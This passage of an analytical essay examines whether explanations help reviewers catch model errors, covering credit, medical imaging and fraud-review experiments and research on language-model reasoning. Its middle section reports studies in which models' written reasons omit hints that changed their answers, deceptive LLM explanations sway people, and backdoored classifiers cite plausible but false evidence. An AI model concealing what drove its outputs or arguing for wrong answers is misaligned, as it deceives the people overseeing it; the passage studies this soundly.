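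The last two groups give the clearest comparison because their explanations differed only in the rule. Adding the rule reduced the share who challenged overreliance by 12 percentage points and the share who challenged neglect by 5. The gap between the first group and the others is harder to interpret. The first group's explanation repeated the applicant's income of £280,000 beside an average of £43,166, while the others had to remember the income from the profile. They may have done worse partly because they lacked this reminder, not only because they knew more about the algorithm's logic.

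The rule made people worse at detecting the neglect error, not just readier to accept any decision. In every group, at least 93% accepted the correct refusal, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 7% and hardly changed. For the neglect error, this gives a *d′* of about 1.6 for the first group and about 1.0 for the group with the rule. The calculation relies on a single correct refusal, which was easy to judge because the applicant had four debt collection accounts, earned £21,117 and was using 96% of the credit limit.

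Some people who challenged a wrong decision misidentified what was wrong with it. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports what share of the people who challenged each wrong decision picked the right reason from a list. For neglect, it was 61% in the first group and 44% in the group with the rule. Multiplying by the shares who challenged the decision shows that 31% of the whole first group and 14% of the whole group with the rule both challenged it and picked the right reason. For wrong input data, the same calculation gives 63% for the first group and 73% for the group with the rule, so the accurate explanation helped more there than the table suggests. Few people correctly chose overreliance, but most of those who got it wrong said that the algorithm had failed to consider something important, which was also true.

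All three groups who learned which inputs the algorithm had used were less accurate than the first group and more confident. The second group was the most confident, not the one with the rule, so confidence didn't rise steadily as accuracy fell. It is also somewhat unclear what people were confident of, because participants were asked how confident they would feel "to disagree with an algorithm-assisted decision if you thought it was wrong". Someone could feel able to complain without being sure of spotting an error.

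The rule also seems to have affected how people saw the whole process. Every message told applicants that the algorithm did not make decisions on its own and that it helped the lender's staff find risky applications. When later asked about this, 46% of the first group answered correctly, compared with 34% of those who had seen the rule. Perhaps an exact rule makes a decision look automatic even when the same message says that staff are involved.

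### Why the rule made people worse

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that more information makes errors harder to spot. A false debt collection account stands out more in a table with one row than in a table with six. They note that this agrees with an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), which found that showing people more information about a model made it harder for them to detect its mistakes.

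The other hypothesis is that participants treat information about the algorithm's logic as confirmation of its decision. For example, if the rule is to refuse anyone with a debt collection account, a participant can see in the file that the applicant has one and conclude that the refusal is correct. The participant has then checked that the algorithm followed its rule, but may never ask whether the rule is a good one.

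Belton and colleagues acknowledge that both ideas are speculative, because they didn't design the experiment to test them. The first fits the result for wrong data. It fits the overreliance result less well, because the third group's explanation had just one row. Adding one sentence to that can hardly have buried anything, yet the share who challenged the decision fell from 71% to 59%. The second idea explains this drop better. It also explains why people with the rule could feel more confident, since they had carried out a check and the decision had passed it.

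The scores should be read with some caution. As in Pafla and colleagues' experiment, participants could score well by being suspicious. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so anyone who challenged every refusal and left the one acceptance alone would have scored 80%, more than the average in three of the four groups. The researchers also counted a decision as wrong if it didn't match their own predictions of missed payments. The applicant with £280,000 a year had paid late and was using 80% of the credit limit, and a cautious lender might refuse such a person anyway. Some of the 49% in the first group who didn't challenge this refusal may have reasonably disagreed with the researchers.

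Participants were also ordinary adults in the role of the applicant. A refused applicant has good reason to look for an error, while a loan officer may have hundreds of other files to review and a manager who dislikes overrides. But the officer knows how heavily income should weigh in the decision. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

### A heatmap on the wrong part of the X-ray

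Clinicians have the knowledge that the FCA's participants lacked. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors.

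The clinicians judged two patients without help and six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model with a systematic bias. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

The researchers had trained the biased models on purpose. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's article from the researchers' university, describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmap for such a patient highlighted areas of low bone density. This explanation was accurate because the model used low bone density to recognise old patients, but low bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia.

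Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions moved them from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A clinician who recognised the bias could have ignored the model and kept an accuracy of around 73%. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still lost 9.1 percentage points. They did 2.3 points better than those who saw only the predictions, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, or they may have prevented up to about two-thirds of the loss, which would be useful but not a full correction.

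Highlighted snow revealed the wolf classifier's flaw, but highlighted bones did not reveal the biased model's, likely in part because recognizing that flaw took more steps. Anyone who sees snow highlighted needs no further inference. A clinician who sees ribs highlighted has to notice that the area isn't lung tissue, think of bone density, connect it with age and conclude that the model diagnoses pneumonia from age. According to Malcom and Smith, Jabbour similarly said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

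The tasks also differed. Ribeiro's students had to say how the classifier worked and whether they would trust it. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians about the patient, as a hospital would. A clinician working out why a patient can't breathe may only glance at the heatmap. Reviewers of payments or loans may also only glance at an explanation, because their job is to decide the case, not to audit the model.

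Malcom and Smith report that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review its reasoning. In this experiment, clinicians received an accurate explanation showing that the model's reason was obviously bad, but the explanation didn't reliably protect them.

Other clinical studies give little reason to expect much more from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw highlights. The second increase was not statistically significant. These figures are averages over all the scans, so they could hide a benefit on the few where the AI was wrong.

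The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. As with the credit decisions, people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it improves their judgement. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the clinical evidence as a whole is weak.

### Bad reasons and missing ones

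People most often caught flaws they could recognise from what was in front of them or from common knowledge. For example, a debt collection account appeared in the message but not in the profile, and snow and the word "Posting" were obviously irrelevant as reasons. If the bank with the postal model gave the true reason for its refusals, its reviewers would probably object, much as most of the law students rejected the bail model when its rules mentioned race.

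Neglect of a relevant input is harder to catch because an accurate explanation lists only what the model used. The reasons given for refusing the applicant who earned £280,000 correctly left out income, since the algorithm hadn't considered it. Readers could notice the omission only if they already believed that income mattered and looked for it. Listing the unused inputs as well might help. The first group's table did roughly that, although it didn't label them as unused.

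Overreliance is difficult for a different reason. A debt collection account is a good reason to doubt an applicant, so the explanation cites a legitimate factor, and the only fault is that the model gives it too much weight. The more exactly the explanation states the rule, the easier it is to confirm that the lender applied it.

Fraud analysts face the same problem with the model that gives new devices far too much weight. Its explanation, "new device, +0.30", is accurate, and a new device is a good reason for suspicion. To see the flaw, analysts would have to know that the figure should have been, say, 0.05, which they can't learn from the payment or from their experience of fraud. The FCA's participants could at least weigh a salary of £180,000 against the debt collection account, but an analyst looking at a stolen card and a new phone may have no evidence on the screen that the model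 is wrong.

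## Written reasons produced by language models

The line "new device, +0.30" gives an analyst a number but no argument for it. A language model can supply one, such as "The buyer used a device that has never appeared on this account and asked for delivery to an address that doesn't match the card. Stolen cards often show this pattern, so I recommend rejecting the payment." Most analysts would find that easier to use than a list of weights. A written reason can also explain how two facts combine, which a single weight for each input can't do. But it is harder to tell what, if anything, the text reveals about the model.

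### How a model comes to write its reasons

The Shapley formula defines what an attribution such as the 0.30 means, even if many readers misunderstand it, and someone who doubts the number can run the same software on the same payment. Written reasons have no such formula. A language model produces text in small pieces, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next after everything written so far. It produces both the verdict and the reasons for it this way, and it never looks up what caused the verdict.

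If a model writes "reject" before giving its reasons, it generates the reasons as a continuation of that text, so they are likely to make rejection look sensible. They can't have influenced the verdict, because the model hadn't written them yet. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning first, which makes their answers more accurate. But the answer still depends directly on the rest of the input, so a line in the case file can push the model towards "reject" even if the reasoning never mentions it.

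The fraud agent in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* had access to the classifier's score as well as the other evidence. Suppose a similar agent recommends rejecting our payment only because of the score, but its written reasons mention only the device and the addresses. The recommendation then just repeats the score, but the analyst sees a suspicious score from one system and a well-argued "reject" from another, and takes them for two independent opinions.

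### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would have to mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned these cues. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six types of hint. Young reports that hints that had influenced the answer appeared in the reasoning only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning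 that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an explanation that is long and looks careful may still be incomplete.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions on subjects from the humanities to graduate-level science. The measure is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

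where an answer counts as changed if it moved to the option in the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. It did in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model had little to do with it.

Young also judged the same texts in another way, first searching for telltale phrases such as "professor said" and then sending any text without one to a panel of three other language models. The two methods often disagreed:

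| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
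| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is the most troubling. It probably arose because many texts mentioned the professor's opinion without giving it as the reason for the answer. For example, a model might write that the professor favours option C and that it will check independently, then argue for C. A reviewer would think the model had considered the hint and set it aside, even though the hint changed the answer.

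The ranking of models also depends on the judging method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 when judged by phrases and a panel (98.9%), but seventh when judged by Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the 2025 study. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the developers may have updated the model, so the higher score doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful.

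Some answers may also have changed to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 of 5,976 answers changed to it. If chance explains that many changes for every hint, it could account for 186 of the 650 cases in the first row. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%, so about half of the remaining cases would still lack an acknowledgement.

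All of these hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, written reasons are least complete when the answer is right. Checking outcomes later would reveal no problem in those cases, just as it revealed none when the analyst stopped a thief for a reason the model hadn't used.

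### What reaches the screen

The figures so far are for the reasoning that comes before the answer, but many reviewers will see only the answer and the few sentences that accompany it. Young searched both the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

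Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and "systematically suppress" it in their answers. The word counts don't prove this. The models may have left out the hint because the researchers asked for only one option, and a short answer omits most of what came before it. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final text will usually not learn about the hint.

The obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the full reasoning, if the provider makes it available, but reading it takes time. In Young's experiment, the median length of the reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (the word fragments that models process), even for multiple-choice questions. A fraud analyst with a long queue is unlikely to read that much for every payment.

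### Finding the step that mattered

Even a patient reader may not be able to tell which parts of the reasoning influenced the rest. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with school maths problems and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write a later sentence again. They counted the removed sentence as an influence on the later one if the new version meant something different.

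One problem was to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would have changed this one if removed, and they saw how the changed sentence would begin. One option restated the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

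The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each answered 50 questions like this. On average they got 29% right, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen3's. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was right on 10 of those 25. Agreement among reviewers would therefore be weak evidence that they had understood the model.

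The result is less damning than it looks. Removing the sentence with the numbers made no difference because the model could still find them in the problem itself. A participant who chose that sentence had a sensible idea of where the 60 came from. The loan applicant with both a past default and heavy debts presented the same difficulty, because deleting either reason left the refusal in place. The test also counted a change in what the model wrote next, even if the final answer would have stayed the same, and the models solved all of these problems correctly.

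The participants may have been able to judge whether the arithmetic was sound, but they couldn't identify the sentences that influenced the model. They would need to do the latter to check premise 1, that the explanation describes what drove the output. The experiment didn't include reasoning about loans or payments, where a reader's knowledge of the subject might help more or mislead more.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

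Written reasons might still help reviewers catch wrong outputs, even if the reasons are unfaithful. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and 30 of the 40 answers were wrong. The participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and reported what they based the rating on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

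| Group of ratings | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

(The figure of 4.53 for hard questions comes from subtracting the reported difference of 0.20.)

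Participants relied on the explanation in about 65% of ratings, for right and wrong answers alike. In these cases, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. They probably often missed the errors because they couldn't answer the questions themselves, and the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did distinguish between the two on easy questions, but on hard questions and in medicine they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

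Across all the questions, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. Assuming individual ratings typically varied by 1.8 points, that gives a *d′* of about 0.2. Easy questions alone would give about 0.7, roughly half the 1.5 for Anna, the imaginary reviewer.

These results don't apply directly to banks or hospitals. Fan and colleagues recruited participants through a US university and an online platform for paid tasks, rather than recruiting professional reviewers. Participants gave trust ratings instead of deciding whether to accept or reject. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, a far higher share than most reviewers would see. The researchers had also discarded the explanations that scored worst for trustworthiness. Every participant saw an explanation with every answer, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations increased trust.

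*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI verdicts given with and without explanations. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict of "true" or "false" and could revise their own. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw an explanation. In one case, the AI called a false headline about the health organisation Planned Parenthood true, and the explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

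A wrong verdict alone raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. The explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did. For false headlines, explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing, so people did pay some attention to the argument. But a false explanation can be perfectly logical, and a reviewer who checks only the logic of such an explanation will find nothing wrong.

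Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they hadn't planned this comparison. The difference may arise because people who already doubt a false headline have much more to revise when the AI labels it true than when it labels it false. The finding therefore doesn't establish that false arguments are more persuasive than true ones.

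In a 2024 preprint by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, people who considered themselves better informed about a headline's subject believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who overestimate theirs could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that real experts would be fooled.

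The preprint also contains an example of how hard it is to prepare explanations that are known to be false. In a separate set of trivia questions, the researchers marked as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black. Their "deceptive" explanation was that the box is bright orange, which is correct.

In both experiments, the researchers chose the verdict and had a language model write an argument for it. The model hadn't reached any of the verdicts through the reasoning it gave, so its explanations of right answers were no more faithful than those of wrong ones. Here too, participants judged only the output, not whether the explanation described the model.

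### An exact quotation from the file

A bank might try to make written reasons more accurate by requiring a quotation for every claim. Software can easily check that the quoted words are in the file, which rules out invented evidence, but a real quotation can still be the wrong reason for the decision.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". They studied text classifiers with a backdoor, meaning that somebody had trained them to give a particular label whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. Even when the trigger determines the label, such a classifier can quote a sentence from the input that fits the label. The quotation may also pass a stricter check, in which the classifier sees only the quoted words and gives the same label again, but that doesn't prove that those words caused the original label.

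The problem can occur without sabotage. The fraud agent that followed the classifier's score could quote "first purchase from this device" word for word from the file. An analyst who checked the quote would find it there and trust the agent's account more, even though the account left out the score.

### Useful without being complete

A good reply to all of this is that reviewers need only enough information to notice when something is wrong, not a complete account of what a model did. Young describes an argument of this kind by Baker and colleagues, that reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it doesn't perfectly match the model's internal computation. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It differs from faithfulness, because reasoning may contain nothing false and still leave out the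 one factor the observer needed to know about.

When an agent's written reasons are incomplete, an acknowledgement that its verdict depended on the classifier's score is very informative, but the lack of one is only modestly reassuring in the full reasoning and hardly reassuring in a short answer. Suppose that the verdict depended on the score in 200 of 1,000 cases, and that the agent acknowledges this in its full reasoning at Young's average rate of 69.7%. An analyst who reads all the reasoning finds 139 acknowledgements. The score decided 61 of the other 861 cases, or 7%, compared with 20% of all cases. An analyst who reads only the final answers, where the rate is 28.6%, finds 57 acknowledgements, and the score decided 15% of the remaining cases.

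The calculation assumes that the reasoning never attributes the decision to the score when the score made no difference. Young judged only answers that the hint had changed, so the experiment provides the equivalent of a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. The analyst also has to know what to look for. An analyst who suspects that the agent copies the score can check for that, much as Adebayo and colleagues' participants could test for a hospital tag once they had thought of it. Without such a suspicion, the analyst has to notice what is missing from a text that already seems to explain everything.

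*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the reply more directly. In its test, a language model answers a question, for example about a patient's heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first would answer a related case, with and without the explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study. They also contained information that an outside observer couldn't have supplied, which suggests they are more than plausible stories.

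Better prediction is evidence, but it doesn't rule out the errors that matter most here. The test takes its related cases from data instead of inventing changes to the original case. This makes the cases realistic, but it may keep correlated facts together, so a false reason can still predict well, as "past default" did for the postal model.

The predictor in this test was also a language model, and the same text may help a person less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test in which both human users and language models make predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Testing people is closer to a reviewer's situation, although predicting what a model will do is still easier than knowing why.

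The reply therefore holds for someone who reads the full reasoning, has a specific suspicion and can follow it up. It is weaker for an analyst who reads a short written summary of a single payment. That analyst can still check the summary's claims, such as whether the device is new, whether the addresses differ and whether stolen cards really show this pattern. Checking them helps the analyst decide about the payment, but the claims can all be true without having influenced the agent.

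Someone can check whether the agent merely followed the score in the same way as for the two banks, by deleting the score from the agent's input and running it again, ideally several times in case the verdict varies even when the input doesn't. If "reject" consistently becomes "accept", the score made the difference, even if it doesn't appear in the written reasons.

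## Analysts reviewing fraud alerts

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, crowd workers or members of the public. Fraud analysts judge payments for a living, so they should be harder to mislead. Two experiments tested three analysts on real payments to a large online merchant, and the second included explanations that were unrelated to how the model reached its output.

### The review band

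The merchant's fraud model gives every payment a score from 0 to 1,000, as Amarasinghe and colleagues describe. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of them) and refuses those that score above 617 (3.2%). Analysts decide on the payments in between, which make up the review band. The merchant's own rules also send analysts some payments from outside the band (6.2% of the dataset). The payment in the first example, with its score of 0.60, equivalent to 600 on this scale, would fall inside the band.

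Analysts mostly see payments that the model can't classify with confidence. About 15% of these are fraudulent, so a score of 600 doesn't mean a 60% chance of fraud. An analyst who approved all of them would be right about 85% of the time but would catch no fraud.

Analysts also work under time pressure. The merchant wants decisions to be fast as well as correct, and managers set analysts' goals, which can change around Black Friday. One analyst told the researchers that the experiment was much less stressful than real reviewing because he or she had far fewer payments to review in the time available.

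Analysts also get uneven feedback on their decisions. If an analyst lets a fraudulent payment through, the merchant finds out when the cardholder disputes the charge, perhaps weeks later. But when an analyst blocks a payment, nobody may ever learn whether it was honest unless the customer complains or someone calls to ask. Analysts get periodic feedback on their performance and on particular mistakes, but only on mistakes that somebody has discovered.

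### A sample that was half fraud

In the first experiment, Jesus and colleagues gave the three analysts payments from the review band, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could only accept or reject each payment. They judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 900 with both the score and an explanation. The explanations came in equal shares from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment through each of the model's decision trees. Each time a tree tests an input, the method credits that input with the resulting change in the score.

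| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score saved them 15 seconds per payment but reduced their accuracy to about chance. Adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08, with a threshold of 0.10), and the recovery was not significant.

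The order of the stages makes the result harder to interpret. All three analysts started with the data alone, so if they grew tired or careless, their performance would look worse in the later stages regardless of what they were shown.

Another problem is that half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the queue the analysts were used to. Analysts used to the lower rate will tend to approve payments, and they approved 77% of the sample when they could see the score. That habit would pull their accuracy towards 50%, but it doesn't explain why they were less accurate with the score than with the data alone.

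The three methods often produced different explanations for the same payment. Each explanation listed six inputs, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared an average of only 23.5% of them, or between one and two. The same input appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, and the analysts thought LIME did the least to speed up their decisions. But their accuracy differed by only about three percentage points across the three methods, which could easily be due to chance.

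### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, which doesn't suit a merchant. For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{good, blocked}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+ \sum_{\text{fraud, passed}} \alpha\,v_i}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{good}} (1 + \lambda)\,v_i}$$

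Here *v* is the value of an order, and λ is what an honest customer will spend later, as a multiple of *v*. If an analyst blocks a good order, β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer's later business. Letting a fraud through costs α times *v*, which covers the goods, the card company's charge and the risk that other thieves hear about it.

The researchers set λ = 3, β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and α = 3, partly from purchase records and partly from what the analysts told them. (The paper prints α as −3, but the formula needs a positive cost.) A good $100 order is then worth $400 in the long run. Blocking it costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, because the customer may well pay with another card and will probably come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

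Suppose ten orders of $100 arrive and two are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 8 × $400 = $3,200. One analyst blocks a good order and approves a fraudulent one, which costs $80 + $300 = $380, or 11.9% of the possible revenue. Another blocks two good orders and stops both frauds, which costs $160, or 5%. Both analysts got eight orders right, so both have 80% accuracy.

The same weights determine when blocking a payment is worthwhile. If a payment has a chance *p* of being fraudulent, approving it costs 3*p* per dollar on average, and blocking it costs 0.8(1 − *p*). Blocking therefore costs less when *p* is above 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. Leaving escalation aside, an analyst should approve a typical payment in the band, where the chance is 15%. A misleading explanation can do damage by raising the analyst's estimate a few percentage points, even if the analyst still thinks the payment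 is probably legitimate.

### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three analysts to review payments they hadn't seen before, 15% of which were fraudulent. This time the analysts could also escalate. They used seven versions of the screen, with 500 payments each. Five versions were the same as in the first experiment, and the other two showed fake explanations. In one, the six lines named inputs picked at random. In the other, they named trivial details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, the number of cents in the price or the last two digits of the card, and each line was randomly marked as counting for or against fraud.

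The researchers assumed that senior colleagues always decide correctly. An escalated payment therefore counts as a correct decision but adds ten minutes to the time.

| What the analysts saw | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Escalated | PDR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
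| With SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random explanations | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant explanations | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In this experiment, the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, although it had lowered accuracy in the first. None of the genuine explanations significantly improved accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful.

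The analysts' accuracy was below 85% on all seven versions of the screen, lower than if they had approved every order. But if they had approved every order, the merchant's regret would have been about 13%, assuming that fraudulent and good orders had the same average value. Regret from the analysts' actual decisions was lower than that on every version.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Five hundred payments include only about 75 frauds, so the analysts' 49.3% catch rate with the score alone has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Regret is also noisy. With LIME, the analysts caught the same share of frauds as with random explanations and blocked fewer good payments, but their regret was higher. The difference must come from the value of the orders, and a few expensive frauds could account for it. The researchers also tried many other weights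 in the regret formula, and none produced a significant difference.

The explanations may have made the analysts more lenient. They caught a smaller share of the frauds with each of the five kinds of explanation than with the score alone. They also refused significantly fewer payments with every kind except TreeInterpreter. But they judged all the payments with only a score first, so they may simply have become more lenient over time.

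Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, repeated the comparison without people. They trained software to predict fraud from the information on the analysts' screen, and it did no better when that information included an explanation. This is to be expected because LIME and SHAP use only the payment's data and the model, so they can't add a new fact about the payment. An explanation might still direct a busy person's attention to the right fact, but this test can't measure that. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, say that such simulations are not designed to mimic how people decide and should not replace studies with people.

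### Cents, seconds and card digits

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information they had. When the explanations were random or irrelevant, the analysts evidently noticed that something was wrong. They rated the information far lower than when the explanations were genuine, and even lower than when they had no explanation, although the transaction data and the score were still on the screen. Their confidence fell back to roughly its level with the score alone.

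The analysts made similar decisions with irrelevant explanations and with LIME explanations. With irrelevant explanations, they approved 85.8% of payments, refused 12.6% and escalated 1.6%. With LIME, they approved 85.2%, refused 12.2% and escalated 2.6%. They escalated least often on the two screens whose information they rated worst. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the analysts could tell reasonable explanations from unreasonable ones but didn't make better decisions as a result.

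That is a little hard on the analysts, because someone who recognises a reason as nonsense can ignore it and judge the payment from everything else. Their regret with the fake explanations was close to their regret with the score alone. The one worrying figure is the 29.9% of frauds caught with irrelevant explanations. With 75 frauds on each screen, chance would produce a gap that wide between this figure and the 49.3% only about once in 65 tries. But it is the widest of many possible gaps, and one of them was bound to look impressive.

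Judging by their review times, the analysts don't seem to have simply skipped the random and irrelevant explanations. The averages in the table appear to include the ten minutes for each escalation. Without those minutes, the analysts spent about 38 seconds on a payment with the score alone, 42 to 49 seconds with genuine explanations, 49 with random ones and 53 with irrelevant ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations during the experiment, since SHAP, which came first, slowed them more than the random explanations did. By this calculation, escalations account for that entire difference.

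These results offer some support for premise 2, that a reviewer would notice an unfaithful explanation, but the test was easy. The number of cents in the price is an absurd reason for suspicion. The analysts also saw the fake explanations in long runs of the same kind, so they had plenty of time to realise that the source was worthless. They wouldn't have that chance with a single misleading explanation among hundreds of sound ones. Unlike the past default that concealed the postal model, neither kind of fake was designed to be plausible but false.

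The results count heavily against premise 4. A merchant's records contain the decisions to accept, reject or escalate, but not the doubts the researchers asked about. Those records alone would not show whether analysts had spent a month with LIME explanations or with explanations about cents and seconds.

Asking analysts how confident they felt wouldn't tell the merchant much either. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, compared with 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also rated the quality of LIME's information highest, but LIME had the highest regret. The difference in regret wasn't significant. The same three analysts had liked LIME least in the first experiment.

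### Three ways of using an explanation

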